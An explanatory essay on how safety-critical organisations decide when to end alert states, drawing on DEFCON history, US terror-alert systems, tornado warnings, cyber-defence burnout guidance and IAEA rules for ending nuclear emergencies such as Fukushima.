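# Standing Down from High Alert: How Safety-Critical Organisations Decide, Time and Announce the Return to Normal

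## What does it mean to stand down from an alert?

An alert state is a declared condition in which an organisation maintains extra readiness or imposes extra restrictions because it believes danger is higher than usual. Armed forces, nuclear plants, volcano observatories, health agencies and, recently, developers of artificial intelligence all declare alert states. A stand-down is a return, by order, to a lower alert state or to normal. Unless the original order set an end date, someone has to decide to stand down, and the signs that a danger has passed are often less clear than the signs that it had arrived.

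### What an alert state consists of

An alert state has five parts: a trigger (the event or judgement that brings it on), measures (what people do differently while it lasts), someone with the authority to declare and end it, a message that carries the decision to those who must act, and a review of whether the organisation still needs the alert. The best-known example is DEFCON (short for "defense readiness condition"), the United States scale of military readiness, which runs from 5 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

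Before 1959, readiness conditions varied from one American command to the next. A declassified history by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, records a concern that so many directives could cause "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, approved a uniform scale in August 1959 and put it into force on 1 November. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* traces the change to communication mix-ups during an air-defence exercise called Top Hand. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) dates the scale's first use to May 1960, after a summit in Paris collapsed over the American U-2 spy plane.

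The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes the Joint Chiefs' definition of each level. In paraphrase, with the code names that the military uses in exercises:

| Level | Exercise name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal readiness, which forces can sustain indefinitely alongside routine training and equipping |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | A closer intelligence watch and continuing analysis of the area of tension |
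| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Certain portions of the forces go above normal readiness |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum, perhaps with some deployments and civil measures |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | The highest state of preparedness to carry out war plans |

These definitions describe postures, but they leave the trigger to judgement and give no condition for lowering the alert level. The separate "defense emergency" has a firmer trigger, which the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes as a major attack confirmed by a senior commander or higher authority. The Joint Chiefs described only DEFCON 5 as indefinitely sustainable, which suggests that they expected higher alert levels to wear on people and equipment.

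The measures come as a package. When ordered to go to DEFCON 3, commanders carry out a set of existing plans. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later studied nuclear command, told Smithsonian magazine that the authorities chose DEFCON 3 on 11 September 2001 because it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. But the same order also shut the blast doors at NORAD's mountain headquarters, put bomber and missile bases on short notice and restricted the movements of the president and vice president, all of which did little to counter hijacked airliners. The forces returned to DEFCON 4 on 14 September. Blair thinks a government that has second thoughts about a worldwide DEFCON order can only rescind it, because nobody can adjust the individual measures.

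The president, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs, together with the commanders of the major commands, have authority over the alert level, though commanders have also imposed alerts on individual units. The more detailed rules are still secret. In the 1984 revision of the emergency procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979), censors removed everything under the heading on the authority to declare an alert. More is public about an agreement that Canada and the United States made in October 1959. As NORAD summarises it, the military chiefs of both countries were to consult their political leaders and agree before NORAD's forces raised their readiness in a period of international tension. They were also to agree on whether to announce the increase publicly, and in what terms. The public text mentions a decrease only once, where it says the commander should receive enough information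 to anticipate "increasing or decreasing" readiness. Parts of the document remain withheld, so a fuller rule may exist.

The message has to reach the right people, and they have to believe it and know what it means. The exercise names in the table are meant to keep people from mistaking a drill for a real alert. Even to military officers, the meaning is not always clear. When the captain of the battleship USS Wisconsin told his crew over the loudspeaker in January 1991 that the ship was at DEFCON 2, one officer turned to a spy novel to look the term up.

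A review is the easiest part to leave out, and the published DEFCON definitions set no date for one. Planners can instead give the order an expiry date, on which the alert ends unless someone renews it. A declassified order for a military readiness test, in the National Security Archive's collection, required all operations to return to normal no later than 25 October. That date was easy to set because the test was not a response to an outside danger.

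Different commands can be at different alert levels at the same time. Smithsonian magazine counts four worldwide DEFCON alerts since 1959 and at least a dozen limited to particular areas. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the Demilitarized Zone, American forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3 as a regional measure. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, went a level higher than most of the forces. In 1973, the Sixth Fleet stayed at DEFCON 3 for about three weeks after the Strategic Air Command had left it. The normal level also varies, since the Strategic Air Command spent much of the Cold War at DEFCON 4. So when Blair calls a worldwide order all-or-nothing, he can only mean the measures within a level, because the forces can come down one command at a time.

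### Readiness, restriction and two meanings of one word

DEFCON is a readiness alert, in which forces prepare to act. In other elevated states, an organisation halts or limits risky work until it is satisfied that the work is safe. This is usually called a safety pause. Examples include a reactor shutdown and the pauses in model training that the AI developer OpenAI announced in 2026.

In February 2024 the director of the Army National Guard halted all its flights after two Apache helicopters crashed within a fortnight. Units were to review their safety policies and procedures in the meantime. Army Times' *National Guard orders aviation safety pause after Apache crashes* (2024) notes that the announcement gave no length for the pause. Such a restriction can be limited in scope, as a DEFCON alert can. USNI News' *Air Boss Orders Naval Aviation Safety Stand Down After Two Crashes* (2020) reports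 that the Navy ordered a similar pause in October 2020, after two crashes three days apart, but only for units that were not deployed.

The services call such a halt a "safety stand-down", which makes the stand-down the start of an elevated state, not the end of one as defined above. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable on Aviation safety stand-up* (2024), Major General Walter Rugen distinguished the 2023 stand-down, when aviation units paused all operations, from the new "stand up", in which crews would do extra training and keep flying. The readiness-test order at the National Security Archive also uses "stand down" for halting routine flying as a step up in alert. The Strategic Air Command was to "stand down" two days before the other commands so that its forces would appear to be growing readier, and the fleet was to stand down its normal training flights to suggest unusual activity.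 It is simplest to call a halt a safety pause and to keep "stand-down" for the return to normal.

Lifting a restriction, which lets people start work, and lowering a readiness alert, which lets them stop, both require someone to judge that danger has fallen far enough. The restriction or alert itself distorts the evidence for that judgement. When helicopters are grounded, a month without crashes is almost no evidence that the fault is fixed. An adversary who stays quiet while bombers stand loaded may have lost interest, or may be deterred by the bombers. In both cases, the organisation cannot be certain that it is safe to stand down until it has done so.

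### Two ways to get it wrong

An organisation can lower an alert too early or too late, and different people pay for each mistake.

| | Readiness alert | Safety pause |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered too early | Forces who meet an attack unprepared, and the people they protect | Crews who return to unsafe work, and anyone near it |
| Lowered too late | Crews who go without rest; rivals and allies who live with the tension | Whoever depends on the halted work; staff who lose practice |

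The strain and risk of staying on high alert can start early, and they are easy to underrate because no single day looks dramatic. The pilot of a two-man FB-111A bomber recalled that in the 1973 alert he and his navigator had slept less than two hours out of thirty-six before their aircraft was ready. The weather was near the minimum for flying and the aircraft was heavier than he had ever flown it. He was "becoming uncomfortable with the odds" of an accident, even without an enemy involved.

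A little arithmetic shows how the two errors pull against each other. Let *h* be the cost of one more day on alert, *p* the chance that the danger strikes during that day, and *L* the extra loss if it strikes when the alert is already down. Another day is worth its price as long as

$$p \times L > h$$

and the time to stand down is when *p* falls below *h/L*. If being off guard would cost a thousand times as much as a day of alert, the alert should stay until the daily chance drops under one in a thousand. This leaves things out. A day of waiting may also bring new evidence, which is a reason to hold somewhat longer than the formula says. And nobody knows *p* with anything like that precision, for a Soviet intervention or for a helicopter fault. The formula also treats *h* and *L* as if one person paid both. A commander who would take the blame for *L*, while the crews carry *h*, has a reason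 to wait too long even with perfect information.

### Six choices in the design of a stand-down

Whoever designs a stand-down can work on each of these quantities, and the work comes down to six choices.

1. The conditions, or step-down criteria, are what must hold before the alert drops by one level. It matters whether they describe a state of the world or merely a finished task. "Units have reviewed their procedures" is a task, and units can complete it without anyone learning why the helicopters crashed.
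2. The hold time is the fixed period for which the alert stays up after the signs of danger have fallen. It guards against a lull that looks like an ending. Many organisations go further and ask for stronger or longer evidence to lower an alert than they needed to raise it, a rule that engineers call hysteresis.
3. The sign-off chain is the list of people or bodies who must agree, and in what order. In effect it settles whose estimates of *p*, *h* and *L* count.
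4. The order of withdrawal determines which units or measures return to normal first. Dropping the most tiring or expensive measures early reduces *h* and keeps most of the protection. In the readiness test, the Joint Chiefs reserved to themselves the decision on when commands would be "selectively returned to normal posture".
5. The announcement tells people that the level has changed and what they should now do. It may have to reach the public, or a rival, as well as the organisation's own staff.
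6. The residual watch is the monitoring, and the capacity to go back up quickly, that an organisation keeps for a time after lowering the alert. It reduces *L*, because an organisation that can be ready again in an hour loses less by an early stand-down than one that needs a week. DEFCON 4, with its closer intelligence watch, can do this job for a force coming down from DEFCON 3.

The choices depend on each other. For example, a good residual watch allows a shorter hold time, and a long sign-off chain acts as a hold time even if nobody intended one.

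### Can organisations design their way to safety?

All this assumes that better procedures lead to fewer disasters, which researchers who study dangerous technology have debated for decades. One side studies high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than their complexity would suggest. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts, one of the founders, dates the research to the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, where she worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, the group did its fieldwork in air traffic control, on the flight decks of nuclear aircraft carriers and in a Californian electricity grid that included a nuclear plant. The political scientist Scott Sagan brought the dispute into the open in the early 1990s with his book *The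 Limits of Safety*. In a passage reproduced in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), he fairly summarises these researchers' shared belief that people are fallible, but a properly designed and managed organisation can compensate for their failings and act more rationally than any one of them.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In his normal-accident theory, which AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarises, two properties make a major accident almost inevitable in some systems, whatever safety measures their operators add. These are complexity, where parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. The first school would see an extra signature on a stand-down order as a safeguard, while a follower of Perrow would see one more part that can fail, and perhaps a reason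 for each signatory to rely on the others. Blair's testimony gives the pessimists some support. He says that Henry Kissinger, who led the group that ordered DEFCON 3 in 1973, "had no clue" about the specific operations that the order set going. That is one former officer's account, but if he is right, the people with the authority to end an alert may not know which operations they are stopping.

Both theories apply less widely than their supporters sometimes suppose. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the findings of the high-reliability school have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason is that reliability differs from safety, since a crew can carry out a dangerous procedure flawlessly every time. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, treats the dispute as one between orientations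 and traditions, which may be why more cases have not settled it. Bourrier (2011) objects that the high-reliability label is now used too loosely. The Berkeley group chose organisations that worked under a strict requirement never to fail, but later writers applied the term to any organisation whose work carries some risk to the public. By the older standard, an aircraft carrier's flight deck qualifies, but a volcano observatory or an AI developer does not qualify merely because the stakes are high. Whether a flight deck's practices would work there has to be settled case by case.

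## Why do alerts outlast the danger, and what does it cost?

Officials who lower an alert will be blamed if an attack follows, but they are seldom blamed for leaving one in place. The harm from a prolonged alert is spread in small amounts across many people, most of whom will never trace it to a decision. This is a reason to expect alerts to outlast the danger even when officials are honest and well informed.

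Under the rule in the previous section, an official should stand down when *p*, the daily chance of an attack, falls below *h/L*, the cost of a day on alert divided by the extra loss from being off guard. An official who would take all the blame for *L* but bears only a hundredth of *h* will wait until *p* falls below a hundredth of *h/L*. Experience doesn't correct this mistake, because the official can credit the alert if nothing happens while it is up, and only a decision to lower it can turn out to be visibly wrong.

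A large cost can go unnoticed when enough people share it, as with tornado warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under such warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. Across a population of roughly 280 million, that is under an hour and about ten dollars per person each year. Unlike tornado warnings, terrorism alerts don't end by themselves, and the United States has tried two ways of running them.

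### The colour-coded years

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels: green (low risk of a terrorist attack), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). It started at yellow. A chronology by the Department of Homeland Security lists sixteen changes after the launch, eight up and eight down, all before the end of August 2006. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* counts seventeen, but in both accounts the level never fell below yellow, and green and blue went unused for the system's nine years.

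The chronology also gives the official reason for each change, so readers can see how long each alert lasted and what ended it.

| Raised | Back to yellow | Days | Coverage | Official reason for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Sept 2002 | 24 Sept 2002 | 14 | Whole country | The 11 September anniversary had passed; disrupted plots |
| 7 Feb 2003 | 27 Feb 2003 | 20 | Whole country | The Hajj pilgrimage had ended; a review of the intelligence |
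| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | 30 | Whole country | A review of the intelligence |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | 10 | Whole country | Fewer warning signs; the Memorial Day holiday was over |
| 21 Dec 2003 | 9 Jan 2004 | 19 | Whole country | Diminished threat; the holidays were over |
| 1 Aug 2004 | 10 Nov 2004 | 101 | Financial firms in and around New York and Washington | Permanent protective measures were in place |
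| 7 July 2005 | 12 Aug 2005 | 36 | Mass transit | Long-term security measures were in place |
| 10 Aug 2006 | Never | about 1,720 | Commercial aviation | None |

The five nationwide alerts lasted nineteen days on average. Four of them were tied to an anniversary or a holiday, and once that date had passed, officials could lower the level without having to claim that al-Qaeda had lost interest. The three later alerts each covered one sector and lasted much longer. A narrower alert costs less, which is a good reason to keep it longer, but these three also had no such date. Eight cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

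When the department ended the 2004 and 2005 alerts, it said that the extra security had become permanent, so the alerts were no longer needed. It didn't claim that the danger to banks or trains had gone. This reasoning lets officials end an alert without being accused of dropping their guard, but it leaves most of the cost in place.

In August 2006, after British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic, the US Department of Homeland Security set the alert level at red for flights from Britain to the United States and at orange for all other commercial flights. The red alert lasted three days. The orange alert was still in force on 2 November 2010, according to an archived page of the department's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010), and ended only when the department abolished the scale in April 2011.

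By then the colours had little practical effect. Congress's auditors surveyed twenty-four federal agencies in 2004, according to the Transparency Policy Project, and sixteen had learned of a higher threat level from the media before they heard from homeland security officials. The agencies also reported that a move from yellow to orange barely changed their practices, because they kept security high all the time. In September 2009 federal agents arrested Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver suspected of planning to build bombs, but the colour stayed the same. The authorities relied on advisories to local police instead, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the newspaper that the scale was a "blunt instrument", because each step up set off a fixed list of actions.

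### "The escalators need to run both ways"

The department's secretary, Janet Napolitano, had by then ordered a sixty-day review. Her task force included mayors, police chiefs, governors and a member of the 9/11 Commission, and it heard from both of her predecessors. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) reports that the task force found public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. The members were evenly split on whether to keep the colours, but they agreed that a reformed scale should have three levels, with "guarded" as the normal one, and that alerts should cover a specific place or industry instead of the whole country.

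The members also saw a problem with lowering the alert level. Frances Townsend, who chaired the task force with Judge William Webster, presented its findings in a public conference call, recorded in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). She said the alert level "goes up, but it doesn't necessarily have a system for going down". The task force had discussed whether the level should drop automatically or only when certain triggers were met. Its report recommended that an alert come down within fifteen days unless credible intelligence gave a reason to keep it up. Only two of the eight alerts in the table would have met that limit.

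One council member, Harold Schaitberger, complained on the call that New York and Washington had been in a "permanent orange" since 2001, and asked how quickly the level would return to normal under the new plan. Webster pointed out that most of the country was at yellow, and said the principle behind the default was that the burden should lie on those who want to keep an alert. This addresses the asymmetry of blame, because an official could prolong an alert under the colour system by doing nothing, whereas the task force's plan would require someone to argue for it.

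### What a long alert costs

The value of such a default depends on how much the extra days of alert cost. The best-known estimate for the colour system came from the United States Conference of Mayors, which put American cities' extra security spending at about $70 million a week during the orange alert of March and April 2003. The mayors wanted federal money, so they had no reason to underestimate the figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* lists the cost of changing levels among the system's unresolved problems, along with vague warnings and the lack of specific protective measures.

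People have died in accidents during military alerts. During the 1960s the Strategic Air Command kept some of its B-52 bombers in the air around the clock, loaded with hydrogen bombs, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 17 January 1966 one of these bombers collided with its refuelling tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. Three of its four bombs fell on land, and the conventional explosives in two of them went off, scattering plutonium over the fields. The Navy took about eighty days to recover the fourth from the sea.

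That year Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, proposed cutting the flights, partly because missiles and warning radars had made them much less necessary. The Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs objected, and a reduced force of four bombers a day kept flying. On 21 January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. One of the seven crew died, and the plane crashed on the sea ice, where its four bombs spread plutonium in the same way. The Air Force took nuclear weapons off the airborne alert almost at once.

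After the second crash, anyone who kept the flights going would have been blamed for a third. The Soviet threat had not shrunk, and McNamara had made his arguments two years earlier. An alert that does such visible harm can end quickly, but this one ended only after two crashes and eight deaths.

The Indian mobilisation of 2001–02 was larger, and its losses were more spread out. After gunmen attacked the parliament in Delhi on 13 December 2001, India moved around half a million soldiers towards the border with Pakistan and kept them there for about ten months. There was no war, but the Indian government later put the army's deaths at 798, more than India had lost fighting Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Mines, road accidents and shelling across the border killed many of them. Estimates of the spending vary widely, but a commonly quoted one is 80 billion rupees, or about $1.7 billion at the time.

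Not all of this resulted from staying too long. Some of it was incurred for whatever the mobilisation achieved, which analysts still dispute. But the second of the crisis's two peaks passed in June 2002, and the order to pull back came only in October.

### Do people stop listening?

A long alert might also lead people to ignore the next one. Terrorist attacks are too rare to provide good data on this. Tornadoes are common enough to study, and about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. An alert that has gone on too long isn't quite the same as one that was wrong from the start, but in both cases officials ask people to take precautions against something that doesn't come.

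In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) ran a regression on United States tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent local warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. The estimates vary because Simmons and Sutter measured the ratio over different areas and periods, but the effect held up across all of them.

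Later research on behaviour has been mixed. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern states and compared their answers with the actual false-alarm ratios in their counties. Those ratios did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they protected themselves.

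The two studies measure different things. People may say in a survey that they take shelter but not do it, in which case the casualty figures would be better evidence. But places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that a regression misses, such as how sturdy the houses are or how hard the storms are to see. If residents don't know their local false-alarm ratio, it is also hard to explain how it could change their behaviour, unless they react to it without being able to report it.

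Even if the effect is real, cutting false alarms can mean missing more tornadoes. In *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a forecaster told The Christian Science Monitor that forecasters' skill hadn't changed in recent years, but they had raised the threshold for a warning, so both false alarms and successful warnings had become less common. Kevin Simmons, the economist who led the 2009 study, told the newspaper he saw merit in reducing false alarms. But his own study with Sutter had found that false alarms and the length of notice affect casualties by about the same amount, so the trade-off may not save lives overall.

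The federal agencies that treated orange like yellow offer more relevant evidence about standing alerts than tornadoes do. Moving to orange changed little for them because they already had most of its measures in place, not because they had become complacent.

### Making a long alert bearable

When a danger lasts, the sensible response is to reduce *h*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, had urged British organisations to strengthen their defences, and months after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 it still could not tell them that the danger was over. In a post that July, the NCSC (2022) pointed out that security teams had already been through a pandemic, a rise in ransomware and Log4j, a serious flaw in widely used software. It warned that long periods of pressure raised the risk of burnout, and with it the risk of unsafe behaviour and errors.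 Past a certain point, then, a heightened posture makes an organisation less secure.

The agency's guidance, as Business Wales' *Avoiding staff burnout during extended cyber threat* summarises it, divides a period of heightened threat into two phases. In the acute phase, an organisation strengthens its defences and fixes weaknesses. In the protracted phase, it maintains a stronger posture against the risk that remains. Eight steps are meant to make this sustainable. *NCSC issues new guidance on long-term cyber resilience* lists several of them:

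- revisit the decisions about risk that managers took in the first rush
- let frontline staff make day-to-day decisions about the threat without extra oversight
- spread the work evenly across people and teams, and make sure that frontline staff can take breaks
- bring forward planned improvements to the network

Reviewing the early decisions is probably the most useful of these for a stand-down. People choose emergency measures in a hurry, and some will tire staff without doing much good. An organisation can drop those while the alert stays in place. Improving the network faster makes the organisation less dependent on staff vigilance, which fades as people tire. The NCSC also advises managers dealing with a live incident to watch for burnout in staff who seem to be thriving, because they can become too invested to notice it themselves.

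This advice draws on experience and common sense, and it comes without any trial showing that organisations that follow it make fewer mistakes. The NCSC may well have been right to expect that the threat might fall again but was "unlikely to return to the previous baseline", and that organisations might keep parts of the stronger posture for good, as American officials did with the banks and the trains in 2004 and 2005. But if the advice makes an alert comfortable, nobody has a reason to ask whether the alert should end.

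### Ten years of expiry dates

The other remedy is to make alerts expire unless someone extends them. In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS), which has no standing level and gives each alert an expiry date. According to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, the secretary may amend, extend or rescind an alert before that date, and the department announces any change through the same channels as the original.

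The department issued no notices for more than four years. In December 2015 it introduced a milder kind, the bulletin, which describes a general threat instead of a specific plot. The bulletin issued after the Orlando nightclub shooting in June 2016 was only the second NTAS announcement, according to HSToday's *DHS Issues New Terror Alert ‘Bulletin’ After Orlando Attack*.

After that, the department routinely renewed its bulletins. By May 2018 it had reissued the 2015 bulletin six times, according to CalHospitalPrepare's *Reissue of the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS) Bulletin* (2018), though the number may be five. George Washington University's *Advisory Archive* includes another bulletin from 4 January 2020, the day after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (2022) describes the June 2022 bulletin,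 which was due to expire that November, as the sixth since January 2021. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025) dates the end of the series to 24 November 2023, so there must have been at least one more. With the June 2025 bulletin, this makes at least fifteen in ten years. The total is probably nearer twenty, because several more could have been issued in the periods these counts don't cover.

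Even good news could be grounds for renewing an alert. Security Sales & Integration's *DHS Reissues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* reports that when the department extended the bulletin in May 2018, it warned that military success against terrorist groups abroad might lead sympathisers to plot attacks in the United States instead of travelling to join the groups. The prediction was reasonable, but if the department can keep an alert because the enemy is losing, it is hard to think of news that would lead it to end one.

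Still, the expiry dates did sometimes end the alerts. The series of bulletins that began in 2021 stopped in November 2023, and none was issued for the next nineteen months. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), issued on 22 June, the day after American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, was set to expire three months later at 11:59 p.m., and nobody renewed it. Because they had expiry dates, NTAS bulletins could not have stayed in force unnoticed for years, as the orange alert for aviation did.

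On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale. The department sent police forces a bulletin about possible lone attackers and cyberattacks, and several big cities increased patrols. But Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026) reports that by 2 March the department had issued no public NTAS notice. The last public bulletin had expired, so the public system showed no warning while the police were on alert. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) called the silence hard to justify, given that the smaller strikes of 2025 had prompted a bulletin within a day.

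### The argument over automatic expiry

An alert's expiry date doesn't show when the threat will end. Nobody in June 2025 had reason to think that Iran would lose interest in revenge by 22 September. Readers can also mistake the date for a forecast, as Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, did when he said that Americans were at greater risk "apparently for at least the next three months" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Threats to the Homeland*, 2025). An enemy can wait for the date to pass. An alert can also lapse because the person who should have renewed it was busy or absent. Standing down too early can lead to enormous losses, as Israel learned in October 1973, some two months after it had relaxed an earlier alert.

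Supporters of expiry dates can accept nearly all of this, because the date is meant to make officials look at the evidence again, not to measure the threat. An alert with no expiry date continues until someone ends it, as Japan's nuclear emergency over Fukushima has since 2011. An expiry date ends the alert unless an official signs a renewal, which takes an afternoon if the danger is real. The 2009 task force also wanted that official to explain the decision in public, according to CBS News. An official who lets an alert lapse may still be blamed for a later attack, but can at least point to a rule.

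The reply is persuasive about alerts that everyone has forgotten, such as orange for aviation, but less so about alerts that officials remember and renew anyway. Officials face the same asymmetry of blame when they renew an alert as when they first issue it, so they will usually find it safer to renew if they can do so on the same grounds as last time. To refuse, they would need agreed conditions for ending the alert, which neither the colours nor the bulletins ever had.

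## What must be true before an emergency is declared over?

Nuclear emergencies have agreed conditions for ending, at least on paper. The fullest list is in *Arrangements for the Termination of a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2018), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safety standards for governments to adopt. Nine other international bodies, including the World Health Organization, sponsored the guide. Most governments had prepared carefully for the first hours of an accident, but the IAEA noted that they had paid less attention to the practical arrangements for ending an emergency. Ciara McMahon of Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, who lectured at a pilot workshop on the guide, told the IAEA that national emergency plans had not covered the subject until then.

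Under the guide, authorities should keep an emergency in place until the relevant conditions hold, and then end it. The requirement to end it is just as important, because an official who fears blame can always find a reason to wait another month. A complete list of conditions removes most of those reasons.

### From response to transition

The IAEA divides a nuclear emergency into three phases.

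| Phase | What happens | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent response | The operator tries to contain the accident; people nearby take shelter, leave or take iodine tablets | Hours to days |
| Early response | Officials use measurements to decide who must move away for longer and which food is unsafe | Days to weeks |
| Transition | Authorities map the contamination, adjust or lift the measures and prepare for the formal end | Days to a year |

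The transition phase starts once the operator has the radiation source under control and the situation is stable. So in a large accident, the emergency may continue for months after the danger has stopped growing. Officials use that time for work they could not do in the first weeks, such as consulting residents and estimating the doses people have received.

What follows an emergency depends on what the accident left behind. In 2003, fuel was damaged at Hungary's Paks plant without a significant release. After an accident like that, the source can return to ordinary regulation, which the guide calls a "planned exposure situation". Chernobyl left radioactive material in the soil, and people had to live with it or stay away. This is an "existing exposure situation", and it needs long-term management that an emergency organisation is badly suited to provide. The IAEA speaks of a "new normality"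 because conditions after the emergency may differ from those before it.

### The conditions

The central condition is stability, which means that the source is under control, nobody expects further significant releases or exposures from the accident, and the situation's likely course is well understood.

Instruments can establish the first part. The other two are about the future, so someone has to explain why no further release is likely. A reactor whose temperature had held steady for a month would not meet them if nobody could explain why. Requiring an explanation protects against a deceptive lull better than waiting does, because a longer quiet period doesn't by itself show what is happening inside the reactor. But the IAEA sets no numerical threshold for "significant" or "well understood", and two competent engineers could disagree about whether a damaged plant passes.

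The guide has a more measurable test for contaminated land. The doses people would still receive should be close to 20 millisieverts a year, the bottom of the range used for emergencies. That is roughly eight times what an average person gets from natural sources.

Authorities must also carry out a new hazard assessment, covering both the current situation and how it may develop. The operator wrote its existing emergency plan for an intact plant. After an explosion, there may be spent fuel in a building without a roof, or contaminated water in temporary tanks, and the old plan will be of little use if the building or a tank fails. The IAEA therefore recommends keeping the emergency in place until the organisations involved have drawn up and coordinated any new arrangements that the assessment shows are needed. Having these arrangements ready reduces *L*, the extra loss if danger strikes after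 the stand-down.

Where contamination remains, the emergency organisation must hand over its authority and arrange to share the data it has gathered before the emergency ends. Otherwise, its special powers and staff could disappear before anyone else is able to enforce a closed zone or keep measuring radiation.

The decision should be formal and public, and emergency plans should name who makes it. Authorities have to consult the people affected before deciding, explain their reasons, and tell them which restrictions will continue and for how long. The IAEA adds that consultation should not unduly delay the decision.

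Among these conditions, stability and dose levels describe the physical situation, while the handover, the new emergency plan and the required register of people who need medical follow-up are tasks. An authority could complete every task while the reactor was still unsafe, so the stability condition can't be traded against the rest. The tasks are most likely to delay the end of the emergency, since each one depends on an organisation finishing its paperwork.

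### How to avoid needless delay

The guide has several ways to stop one slow task from holding up everything else.

Authorities can end the emergency area by area. A lightly contaminated town may return to normal management while the land next to the reactor is still under emergency rules. The whole emergency ends when it has ended in every area. The plant's operator usually has to confirm first that the relevant conditions hold on the site, because a town is not safe if the nearby reactor may release more radioactive material. Neighbouring places then have different rules at the same time, which the IAEA concedes is hard to manage and explain.

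An organisation can declare an emergency over before its formal emergency plan is finished if a temporary team can already respond to a new accident. Formal plans need approval from many people, and waiting for their signatures adds little safety once that team is in place.

For accidents where the radiation source will return to ordinary regulation, authorities would normally need an analysis of the cause and a plan to correct it before ending the emergency. Because that can take a long time, the IAEA suggests that they consider restricting or forbidding use of the source in the meantime, so that the emergency can end before the investigation does. Suppose a hospital's radiotherapy machine has given patients too high a dose, as happened in Panama in 2000–2001. Once the machine is locked and the patients are under care, little still calls for an emergency response, even if nobody yet knows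 what went wrong. The hospital can then replace the emergency with a safety pause, which is much easier to maintain but which someone will have to lift later.

An emergency can end with some land still closed, but authorities have to mark out the areas where nobody may live and set up a way to enforce the restrictions. They may also end the emergency in places that can't meet the national dose criteria in a reasonable time, if no further worthwhile action is feasible and doses are below the levels that would call for new protective measures.

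With these devices, the IAEA thinks a day to a few weeks may be enough to end a small emergency, such as a transport accident. For a large one with serious contamination outside the plant, it proposes several weeks to a year. These are planning estimates from past accidents, not fixed waiting periods. Governments should work out their own for different kinds of accident before one happens.

"Interim" arrangements could become permanent. Once the emergency is over, there is less pressure to finish the investigation or the new plan, and the guide relies on ordinary regulators to supply that pressure. No one has tested whether countries that follow the list end their emergencies sooner or more safely than others. The IAEA drew the list from experience with accidents, including Goiânia, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, which differ too much to support a comparison.

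### Fukushima: an emergency without an end

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and the cores of three reactors melted over the following days. The prime minister declared a nuclear emergency on the evening of the earthquake. The declaration still appears to be in force more than fifteen years later, over fifteen times as long as the IAEA's upper estimate for a large accident.

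The best evidence that Japan's nuclear emergency declaration is still in force is indirect. The government set up a nuclear emergency headquarters to last until the prime minister cancels the declaration, and the headquarters still exists. A July 2026 progress report from its local office in Fukushima lists 32 staff, whose work includes issuing passes for the closed zones, managing the gates and helping former residents make short visits. *Important Stories on Decommissioning* (2026), a February brochure from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), also lists an office of the headquarters among its publishers.

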